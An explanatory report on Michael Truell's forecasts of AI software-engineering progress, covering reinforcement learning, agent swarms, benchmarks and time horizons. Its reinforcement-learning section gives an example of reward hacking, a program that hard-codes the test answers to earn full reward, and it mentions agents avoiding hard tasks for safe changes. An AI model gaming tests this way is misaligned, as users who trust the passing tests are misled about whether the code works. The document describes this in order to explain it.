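# Michael Truell's forecasts of AI capability in software engineering

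## Who is Michael Truell, and what does he mean by automating programming?

Michael Truell is an American software engineer and the chief executive of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for writing software. He studied computer science and mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded Cursor in 2022 with three fellow students, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August 2026 that its sale to Elon Musk's SpaceX was complete, and on 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor app Grok Build. Truell still runs the business, which is now a SpaceX subsidiary. He made his forecasts while the company and the app were both called Cursor.

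Since 2024, Truell has said in interviews and posts what makes AI better at programming, which parts of the work will be hard to automate, and how soon AI might do the rest. He is well placed to know because Cursor can see where programmers accept or correct an AI's work. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, since Cursor sells AI programming tools.

### The work and the tools

Programmers use a code editor to write source code, which is text in a formal language such as Python or TypeScript that a computer follows exactly. In October 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, Truell compared the editor to a souped-up word processor that colors the parts of the code for easy scanning, links each name to its definition and flags simple errors. Most professionals work on existing software, so besides writing code, they find out how the software behaves, decide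 what should change and test their edits. They then submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review and either merge or reject.

A codebase is all the source code of a piece of software, and a large company's can run to millions of lines. In *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, Truell gave the journalist Casey Newton the example in August 2025 of Salesforce, a business-software company whose programmers have to edit a "ball of mud" of tens of millions of lines whenever they change anything. He said outsiders rarely see this, so the slow pace of software releases shocks them.

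A job that Lunnemark described on the Lex Fridman Podcast shows where a programmer's time goes. Cursor's code used a slow mechanism to carry information from one part of the program to another, and the team wanted to replace it with an object that the code passes explicitly. The change can be described in one sentence, but it affected the entire codebase, and Lunnemark spent about five days on it even with the AI tools of 2024. He hoped that a programmer would one day be able to show an AI a couple of examples and have it make the rest of the changes in ten minutes.

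The size of a codebase is a problem for AI too. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a codebase like Salesforce's does not fit. Cursor therefore trained search models that pick out the relevant parts and pass them to a larger model. In a spring 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, a show about building products, Truell compared these search models to a miniature Google search.

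The simplest AI help for a programmer is autocomplete. Cursor's version, Tab, uses the programmer's last few edits to predict the next ones, including edits in other files, and the programmer accepts each with a keystroke. Code suits this better than prose does. Truell said on Lenny's Podcast that the next 5 to 30 minutes of a programmer's work are sometimes entirely predictable to someone looking over their shoulder, whereas the next paragraph of an email seldom is. The predictions have to arrive within 300 milliseconds, so Cursor trains its own fast models. By August 2025, Tab was making more than a billion model calls a day.

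A coding agent carries out a whole task in many steps, reading files, editing code, running it and fixing the errors, while the programmer watches and intervenes. A cloud agent does the same on its own remote computer without a person watching each step, and one programmer can run several at once.

Suppose a shop wants to store a phone number for every customer. With Tab, the programmer adds the number to the customer record, and Tab suggests the matching edits to the order form and the database. With a coding agent, she describes the change and follows the work as it happens. If she assigns it to a cloud agent in the morning, she may have a pull request to review after lunch. Her part shrinks from typing edits to describing the change and reviewing the result. Truell later divided the history of AI coding into three eras along these lines.

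### A company founded on a forecast

Cursor grew out of a prediction about AI. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published papers on scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computation. They studied pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. They found that each tenfold increase in size, data or computation cut the model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. This looked to Truell like predictable progress "even if we didn't have any more ideas", as he put it on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Sanger recalled on the same podcast that he went through anger and denial after Truell asked him why scaling should not be enough for massive gains, before he accepted the point.

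The curves did not show whether a better text predictor would be useful. The founders saw that it could be in 2021, when they used GitHub Copilot, an early AI autocomplete for code that suggested the next line or few lines as a programmer typed. Truell told Newton that its output was sometimes obviously wrong and that he could not fully trust it. But it was still the first product built around AI that the founders found useful, and the most useful new programming tool they had adopted in a long time. Sanger gave up his favorite editor to use it.

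Their resulting plan was to pick one kind of knowledge work, not necessarily programming, and build the best tool for it. They would watch where AI helped and where people had to correct it, then use that record to improve the tool and its underlying models. They also asked how they would keep improving the models once scaling and pretraining stopped yielding gains. Truell's main answer now is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

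The four founders first chose to work on computer-aided design, the software mechanical engineers use to draw parts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO is a former Google intern* that Truell considered the field "sleepy and uncompetitive", while programming seemed crowded. The project went badly because none of them was a mechanical engineer, existing models were of little help, and the internet held few of the 3D designs they would have needed to train their own. They turned to code after four months by one of Truell's accounts, and about six by another, having decided that the companies already there lacked ambition.

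Early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 at the end of 2022 strengthened the founders' belief in this. Truell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the improvement made the theoretical gains concrete, and that it then seemed all of programming would flow through such models. So the founders built an entire editor rather than a plug-in for someone else's, which would have left them little room to change how people program.

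The scaling bet was a forecast that models would improve, but it didn't specify any task they would perform by a given year, so improvement at almost any speed would have confirmed it. Sanger made a bolder bet in June 2022, wagering with Asif's roommate that a model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2024. Asif thought he was delusional, but a Google DeepMind system missed the gold threshold that summer by only one point.

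### The minimal intent necessary

Truell says he wants programming to work so that a person gives only the "minimal intent necessary" to build the software and the computer fills in the gaps. He told Newton that things that are simple to describe currently take large teams many thousands of hours to get working at professional scale. He wants the effort to be more in proportion to the description.

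Intent here consists of decisions. Someone who orders an online shoe store has to state that customers may return shoes within thirty days, because the computer has no way to know it, but should not have to state that a price is a number. Asif had made the same point when he explained Tab, saying that once a programmer has expressed an intent, some of the remaining edits carry "no new bits of information" and the machine should supply them. Truell's goal extends this from the next edit to the whole program. People's share of the work can therefore become very small, but it cannot reach zero unless they stop caring which program they get.

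Truell expects engineers to be left with deciding how software should behave. On Lenny's Podcast, he said that being an engineer would come to feel like being a "logic designer", with more attention to what a program does and less to how it does it. He divides the definition of software into how it looks and how it works. Designers have good tools for drawing how it looks, but code is still the best representation of how it works. He expected "taste" to become more valuable and carefulness less so, though he granted that "taste" might be the wrong word, since he meant having the right idea of what to build.

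Truell expects programming languages to develop into something logic designers could write in. He described a language to Newton as a user interface that lets programmers specify exactly what the computer should do and read exactly what the software does now. He expects languages to become higher-level, leaving more of the detail to the machine, and less formal, closer to English or to pseudocode, the loose outline programmers sketch before writing real code. A rule such as "refunds over $500 need a manager's approval" might then be one editable sentence, where today it may be scattered over several files.

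He described the compression as hundreds of thousands of lines in place of millions, roughly a factor of ten. That would still leave a company like Salesforce with millions of lines. In 2024 he had imagined that a programmer could choose the level of abstraction at which to view a codebase, edit the pseudocode, and have the changes carried down into the formal code. He called the idea fuzzy and said time would tell whether it worked.

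Many people in the field expect a simpler arrangement, in which anyone can ask a chat box for software and then ask for changes. Truell told Newton that this could go very far but that he did not think it could be the end state. He objects that chat is too imprecise, because a person who wants to move a button by a few pixels, or change one condition in a pricing rule, has to be able to point at it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had also said that in the engineering he values, much of the design happens along the way, through many tiny decisions and trade-offs between speed and cost. People outside the trade, he said, imagine that engineers carry out a complete specification. Someone who communicates only through a text box leaves those decisions to the machine. He made an exception for tasks such as a well-specified bug fix, where a short description is enough to define a correct result.

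One can answer that executives have always obtained software this way, by talking to an engineering department and leaving the small decisions to it. Truell's case therefore depends on how many of those decisions people will want to make themselves. On Lenny's Podcast, he acknowledged that he preferred human control partly for personal reasons and partly because he thought the models of the day had "massive issues". Better models weaken only the second reason. The show's host also suggested that Truell might be biased towards a future with editors because he sells one.

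Precision also separates his goal from vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI without reading the code it writes. Truell too wants people to make professional software "perhaps without even really looking at the code", but they would read and edit a higher-level description instead. Vibe coders have no such description, and he said on Lenny's Podcast that they soon build something too big for them to change. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds 'shaky foundations'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that by December 2025 he was warning of "shaky foundations" on which things eventually start to crumble.

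### Three meanings of "automation"

Talk of automating programming runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

| Claim | What to measure | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | The share of new code that comes from a model | Steer, correct and test every change |
| AI completes most tasks unaided | The share of assigned tasks that need no human repair | Choose the tasks, judge the results, do what is left over |
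| Software needs no professional engineers | Whether untrained people can build and maintain professional software | State what they want |

An AI can score high on one measure and very low on another. If it writes 95 lines of each of ten 100-line tasks, and a programmer has to find and rewrite the other five lines each time, the AI has written 95 percent of the code but completed no task unaided. Something close to this has happened in practice. Wolff, in *Engineering at AI Speed*, described how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ships 90 percent of its production code with its own agents, and how the bottleneck moved from writing code to making decisions about architecture. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, wrote that the biggest bottleneck was checking what the agents produce.

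How much an AI completes unaided also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours of work. If nine tasks take a person an hour each and a tenth takes two working weeks, an AI that does only the nine short ones has completed 90 percent of the tasks but about 10 percent of the work. The tenth is an example of long-horizon work, which would take a skilled person days or weeks and needs a consistent plan throughout. Such work favors a worker who remembers and learns from earlier mistakes, as people ordinarily do. AI researchers call this ability continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after training has ended.

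Even an AI that completed most tasks would not by itself make engineers unnecessary, because the amount of software people want is not fixed. Truell told Newton that at some companies, work that once took eight hours now took five or six, but programmers were not going home earlier because demand had absorbed the time saved. *The rise of Cursor*, in Lenny's Newsletter, summarizes his view that the need for engineers will grow as AI opens up new uses for software.

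Truell aims to automate nearly all code writing and a growing share of whole tasks. In August 2026 Cursor described its history as a move from completing a few lines of code to building "AI teammates" that can take on real work. Truell expects the profession's entry requirements to fall until building software no longer takes long experience with programming languages, but he has not forecast the end of the profession. He told Newton that even when anyone can build software, the people who care a great deal about tools, about 5 percent of the world, will make most of what everybody else uses. That is some 400 million people, far more than program for a living today.

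The three claims still diverged at the end of November 2026, when Rachitsky (2026), in *Coding is solved*, interviewed Simon Willison about what it feels like to be a working engineer. Willison, an engineer for 27 years, said the job had changed more in the past year than in the rest of his career.

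## What does he think makes models better at programming?

Truell gave his fullest answer on 4 August 2025, when Newton interviewed him for Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. He said that pretraining ever larger models on internet text had been one important source of AI progress, but that this had "largely run its course", though there was still more to do. He said reinforcement learning had since "picked up the torch", and compared it to teaching a model to play games, as researchers had done with Go and the video game Dota in the 2010s.

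He also explained why programming had gained more from AI than most other work. Programs are text, which is the medium AI researchers have mastered best, and the internet holds a great deal of open-source code to pretrain on. Programming is also "pretty verifiable", as reinforcement learning requires, since anyone can run a program and see what it does.

### How a model learns from running code

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate code that people have published, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning grades code that the model writes itself. Suppose a shop charges $5 for shipping but ships orders of $50 or more for free, and the task is to write the function that works out the charge. One round of training has four steps:

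1. The model writes several programs for the same task, say four.
2. A computer runs each program on test orders of $20, $50 and $80, for which the right charges are $5, $0 and $0.
3. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
4. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the above-average ones and less likely to write programs like the rest.

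The first program gives free shipping only above $50, so it fails on the $50 order. The second gets the boundary right and passes. The third crashes. The fourth lists the three test orders with their correct charges instead of applying a rule, and it passes too. The average reward is 0.5, so the second and fourth programs score +0.5 and the others −0.5. Over many thousands of tasks, crashes and boundary errors become rarer, although nobody has shown the model a correct solution. If all four programs had passed or all four had failed, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Training therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

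The fourth program is useless to the shop but earns full reward. A test with a $60 order would expose it. It is harder to write tests that catch code a colleague couldn't read and change next year, or a misunderstanding about whether the shop meant $50 before or after a discount. The rules of Go determine who has won, but in programming someone has to write the tests, and the model learns what the customer wants only as far as the tests cover it.

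A computer can still grade millions of attempts like these with little computation beyond running them. Someone has to judge every attempt at a product design or a legal strategy, which is slow, and judges disagree. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at tasks whose results a machine can check.

### Learning from use

Truell's second source of progress is the record of people's corrections, which provides some of the information that tests leave out. The founders planned from the start to learn from it. Tab is the simplest case, because a programmer judges each suggestion by accepting it or typing something else. Cursor trained Tab on this record, and Truell told Newton in August 2025 that the model was in its fourth or fifth generation. Tab handles so many calls that Cursor would collect a million useful examples a day even if only one call in a thousand taught the model something.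 Each example would show whether a particular programmer wanted a particular edit at that moment, which no prepared test can do. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, though, because a programmer may accept a plausible line and find the bug a week later.

Composer, Cursor's family of models for coding agents, learns from use less directly. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes the training. The team started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cursor has said that this base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model. The team first continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the product's own tools and a mix of tasks that reflected its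 most common uses.

The team also built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions. The median task there takes 181 changed lines, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the median request is only 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055. The model has to work out more of what the person wants from less. These are the scores, in percent, when Cursor ran each model in its own software:

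| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing reported bugs) | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Cursor's training added 25 points to the base model's score on CursorBench but only about 9 on the public test, SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi, the base model, on the public test, which would leave almost no gain. The public test may miss what working programmers need, as the team argues, or the training may have fitted the model to the kind of task in Cursor's own test. Cursor's customers would benefit either way, but only the first explanation supports Truell's belief that product data makes models better at programming in general.

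The team also had to reward qualities that tests don't measure, such as coding style and clear communication, and it penalized the model for leaving its to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model sometimes began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, or stopped using any tool but the command line. The team watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

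### Why he expected slower progress

Truell thought that AI would take decades to transform the world. He told Newton that AI progress had come from a few really important ideas, with lots of details to fill in between them. He estimated that the whole industry produces a paradigm-changing idea perhaps once every three years, and argued that this rate "hasn't budged that much" even though far more people work on deep learning than fifteen years ago. If he is right, hiring more researchers won't bring the next such idea much sooner, and any work that current methods can't do will have to wait for it. He suspected that continual learning was one such problem.

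He also sees models' abilities as a "jagged peak", with some far above others. He warned against treating models like people, because someone who sees a model do one thing at a superhuman level may assume it will soon be great at everything. Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect uneven abilities, since it first improves skills whose results can be checked.

Benchmark results only partly support Truell's view that models' abilities are uneven. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, one number per model explained 71 percent of the variation in scores on average. It would have predicted scores badly if abilities were wildly uneven. Still, Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test that uses images, where Gemini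 models did better than predicted. But most benchmarks pose questions with checkable answers, so this method would miss the deepest gaps that Truell has in mind.

His three-year figure is harder to test, because he did not define what counts as a consequential idea. If the scaling papers of 2020 and the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, both count, the gap between them is four years, but two events are too few to establish a rate. He also assumes that the details filled in between big ideas add up to relatively little.

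### Had pretraining run its course?

In November 2026, OpenAI published perplexity figures that bear directly on Truell's claim about pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity reflects pretraining alone, so it can help separate pretraining's contribution from that of the other source of improvement.

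The figures show that he was right about OpenAI at the time he spoke. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

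Then pretraining started to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it gained the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the slowdown came from a problem at one company, not from a limit of pretraining itself. Truell's remark that there was more to do in pretraining has held up better than the claim that it had "largely run its course".

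The recovery did not make models improve seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which perplexity does not measure.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning also seem to work together more than Truell's image of a passed torch implies. The Cursor Research Team gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also earned more reward in reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining,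 capability rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open models. If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov doubts can be assumed, better pretraining still accounts for roughly half of their improvement.

Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve on a lucky attempt. If so, the share of tasks it solves at least once in many tries should stay flat as its average performance improves. Both rose during Composer 2's training, so in this case the model also seems to have become able to solve a wider range of tasks.

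### Small improvements and large ideas

Much of the recent progress came from better methods rather than bigger training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, fewer than outsiders had assumed. That count includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

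Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this progress with the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of more than 200 over the three years between two of Truell's big ideas. The estimate is very uncertain, since the three families gave yearly factors from 1 to 50.

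None of this refutes Truell, because "algorithmic progress" covers large ideas as well as small ones, and reasoning models count towards it. The timing helps to separate the effects of large ideas from those of small ones. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. A rare, large idea should produce this kind of acceleration. But even at the slower pace, more computation and ordinary refinements would have closed the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in three years.

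Anthropic's models began improving faster later, in late 2025, and people disagree about why. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress had each sped up once, by about a factor of two. He suggested that both gains came from reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI did. This would fit Truell's theory well.

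METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also had more computers to test ideas on. His model assumes that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the researchers, human or AI, raises the rate of progress by 46 percent, and doubling both researchers and computers doubles it. If this is roughly right, more effort speeds up ordinary progress. Truell's claim that effort doesn't speed up paradigm-changing ideas could still be true, but it would matter less.

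One of Composer 2's methods shows how much a small improvement can help with a large problem. Long tasks overflow a model's context window, so the Cursor Research Team trained Composer to pause, summarize its work and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favors summaries that keep what matters. Composer can now work through far more material than fits in its window, without a new paradigm. The method does not preserve the model's knowledge of the codebase for the next task.

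## Which parts of software work does he expect to stay hard?

In June 2025, on Y Combinator's interview show (How to Build the Future's *Cursor CEO*), and again with Newton in August, Truell described what was stopping coding agents from doing all of a programmer's work. He said models don't learn a codebase or a company the way an employee does, have trouble using software through a screen, and may lose track of what they're doing on tasks that would take a person weeks. In June he also said that coding without reading the code doesn't work on large software that has to last for years. He expected further obstacles that nobody had thought of yet.

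### Learning a codebase and an organization

Truell told Newton that the field had no "amazing solution" to continual learning, the problem of getting models to keep learning as they work. An engineer who has spent a year in a job knows which parts of the code are fragile, which fixes colleagues have already tried and whom to ask about billing, while a language model starts each task with only its training and what fits in its context window. Truell described two possible solutions, but expected a better one to take time because he thinks such ideas are rare.

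One candidate is a very long context window. On How to Build the Future, Truell estimated that 10 million lines of code come to perhaps 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The host had just mentioned that usable windows of 2 million tokens were only a few months old. At Truell's ratio, a window of that size holds about 200,000 lines, or 2 percent of a 10-million-line codebase.

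Truell told Newton that both candidates had "big issues" without listing them, but he had named several in June. A model would have to take in 100 million tokens at a bearable cost and then focus on the parts that matter. The cost can grow much faster than the window. In the standard design, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so a window 50 times longer needs about 2,500 times as many comparisons, though newer designs reduce this. Truell also thought that the companies training models had too little good long-context data to teach them to use such a window. The window would also have to include more than code, because engineers also know the history of what their company has tried, much of which nobody has written down.

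The other candidate is to train the model on whatever it needs to learn. Truell's example was visual taste, which he believed AI companies had improved by collecting data and running reinforcement learning on it. He called this "kind of a hack around the continual learning problem", and said it worked for taste because enough people care about it to justify the cost. The cost is harder to justify for something only one company needs the model to know, such as that its billing code breaks when a customer changes currency mid-month. New training can also damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

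Cursor has since taken a simpler route by having agents keep notes. On 10 September 2026 it launched Projects, in which a coordinator agent takes on a large piece of work and directs other agents without writing any code itself. Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects* that the agents record what they learn about the codebase and how the team likes things done in files that all later agents can read. If one agent works out how to test a service, the others can follow its instructions.

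Lindh writes that Projects maintains context "over months of work". This is a company's claim about its own product, and the announcement includes no test of how much a Project retains or how often its notes are wrong. According to the announcement, new users merge 30 percent more pull requests, and people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. But the heaviest users may already have been the most productive programmers, and the number of pull requests is weak evidence of their size or quality.

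Good notes can help a capable agent, but it still starts each session with no memory of earlier work. The notes contain only what earlier agents selected, and reading them uses up part of the context window. The model itself has learned nothing, so Truell's problem remains, though it may matter less in practice than he expected.

### Using software as a person does

Programmers run their code and try out the result. An order form can pass all its tests while a cookie banner covers the "Buy" button, a problem anyone looking at the page would notice. Truell told Newton that agents would need to click buttons and use the software they had built. They would also need to use other people's tools, such as Datadog, which engineers use to monitor software that customers are using. He had said in June that an engineer who could manage without running the code would be "way superhuman".

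To use a program this way, an agent takes a screenshot, finds the button's coordinates, clicks there and takes another screenshot to check the result. A speaker from Cursor on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, summed this up as "pixels in, coordinates out". He said that giving agents a full cloud computer, with apps on it, had made a big difference inside the company, where staff had gone from using agents for small wording changes to having them build new features.

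Truell's February 2026 post on a third era of software development described fleets of agents taking on whole bodies of work. Cursor presents Projects as the implementation of that vision. Each Project runs on its own computer, and when something needs testing on the programmer's machine, the coordinator starts an agent there too. By Cursor's account, agents can therefore now do what Truell said they would have to do. Cursor gives no figures on how reliably they do it with an unfamiliar tool.

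### Staying coherent for weeks

In August 2025, Truell said that models could work coherently for minutes and in some cases hours, but that the equivalent of weeks of human work was "a different thing". He wasn't sure the models' architecture would allow it.

Small mistakes are one reason long tasks may stay hard. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never repairs a mistake, completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time. It completes 1,000 steps without error about once in 23,000 attempts. To finish long tasks, an agent therefore has to notice and fix its errors, which requires remembering what the work was supposed to achieve.

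Cursor tried a task of this size in the winter of 2025–26. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Lin used a swarm of agents to build a web browser from scratch. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked so that no two agents took the same task. Some held their locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Without locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

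Lin then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the codebase and created tasks, and each worker completed one task, ignoring the rest. At the end of each cycle a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. The swarm ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak and that nobody could steer them once they had started. The agents also compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, the kind of visual checking Truell had asked for.

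Truell posted that the browser "kind of works". The post received more than 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. Red Hot Cyber reports that Truell acknowledged the browser was far behind WebKit and Chromium, which Safari and Chrome are built on, but said that simple websites loaded quickly and mostly correctly.

Outside developers had trouble building the browser at first. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 compiler errors and could not find a version among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Three days later, after Cursor had added instructions, Willison (2026) built it and got a working window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own blog were legible, with obvious glitches. In a discussion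 posted by lumpa, Willison wrote that it had been possible to build the project all along, and that people had misread its failing automated checks. The disagreement may partly stem from Lin's decision to let agents submit small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few changes later. Lin explained that requiring every version to compile would have held up the whole swarm.

The million lines are also a poor measure of what the swarm achieved. The browser was supposed to be written from scratch, but the agents used an existing library for page layout. The critic who couldn't compile it then built his own browser. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that he directed a single agent for three days and produced 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages without outside Rust libraries.

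In July 2026, Lin compared the old swarm with a redesigned one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone (*Agent swarms and the new model economics*, 2026). He graded both on tests the agents had not seen, which gave a clearer measure of success than the swarm's previous large test. When both used Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80 percent of the tests in four hours, while the old one spiraled out of control and Lin had to pause it before its second hour. The new swarm did better with every combination of models he tried, so the gain came from coordination.

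Lin thinks single agents drift because they have to hold the overall goal and the current detail in one context window, so they either forget the goal or do the detail badly. In his swarm, planners never write code and workers never plan, so neither's context window fills up with the other's work. Truell worried that agents would not stay coherent for weeks, and no single agent in the swarm does, but the plan does. SQLite suits this arrangement because its documentation describes what the program should do. Even so, the resulting database fails a fifth of its tests, so nobody would trust it with their records.

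METR estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has even odds of solving a task that takes an expert five hours, though the model itself may need far less time. In June 2025, Truell recalled a figure of about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours early the next year, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few long tasks.

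METR added much longer tasks for its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week is roughly forty times the figure Truell recalled 17 months earlier. Fithian's analysis of 228 tasks gives a reason to take the later part of the rise seriously. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so small improvements in ability were enough to produce the early gains in that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length.

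METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizon estimates on METR's scale with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update also found weaknesses in tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

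Agents have also completed a mathematics project much larger than the browser. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians had since been trying to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude did this in 11 days, largely on its own, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was working on a formal proof, congratulated Anthropic in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

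Those agents also drifted at first, losing track of the project as it grew, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*. The report puts code from those attempts at only about 7 percent of the finished work, excluding boilerplate. The agents recovered when the team gave them a shared map of theorems, which showed what they had proved and what each remaining theorem depended on. Plain-language descriptions let agents find and reuse one another's results. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

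The proof is longer than the 10-million-line codebase Truell used as his example in June 2025, and no agent needed to read all of it. That is strong evidence against his doubt about long tasks. But Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the errors that ruin long software projects can't build up unnoticed. The agents also knew from the start exactly what they had to prove.

### Code that has to last

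On How to Build the Future, Truell said that it hardly matters if nobody reads a startup's early code, which may be around for only weeks, but that it does matter when dozens or hundreds of people work on millions of lines for years. In December 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he warned that vibe coding creates "shaky foundations" that cause trouble as people keep building on them. He compared it to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards or how the wiring runs.

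Suppose an agent building a shop's mobile app doesn't find the existing function for the discount rule, so it writes a second version. Both versions work, but if someone later changes only one, customers will see different prices on the phone and the website. Lin found the same fault, which he calls split-brain design, in his swarms, where two planners would independently implement one concept in different ways.

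The browser is an example of how this can damage a codebase within weeks. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Software Improvement Group, which rates code, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, placing it in the bottom 5 percent of the systems the firm compares. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti". He supported using AI to build a browser engine, provided that agents filled in features and human experts set or approved the patterns they followed.

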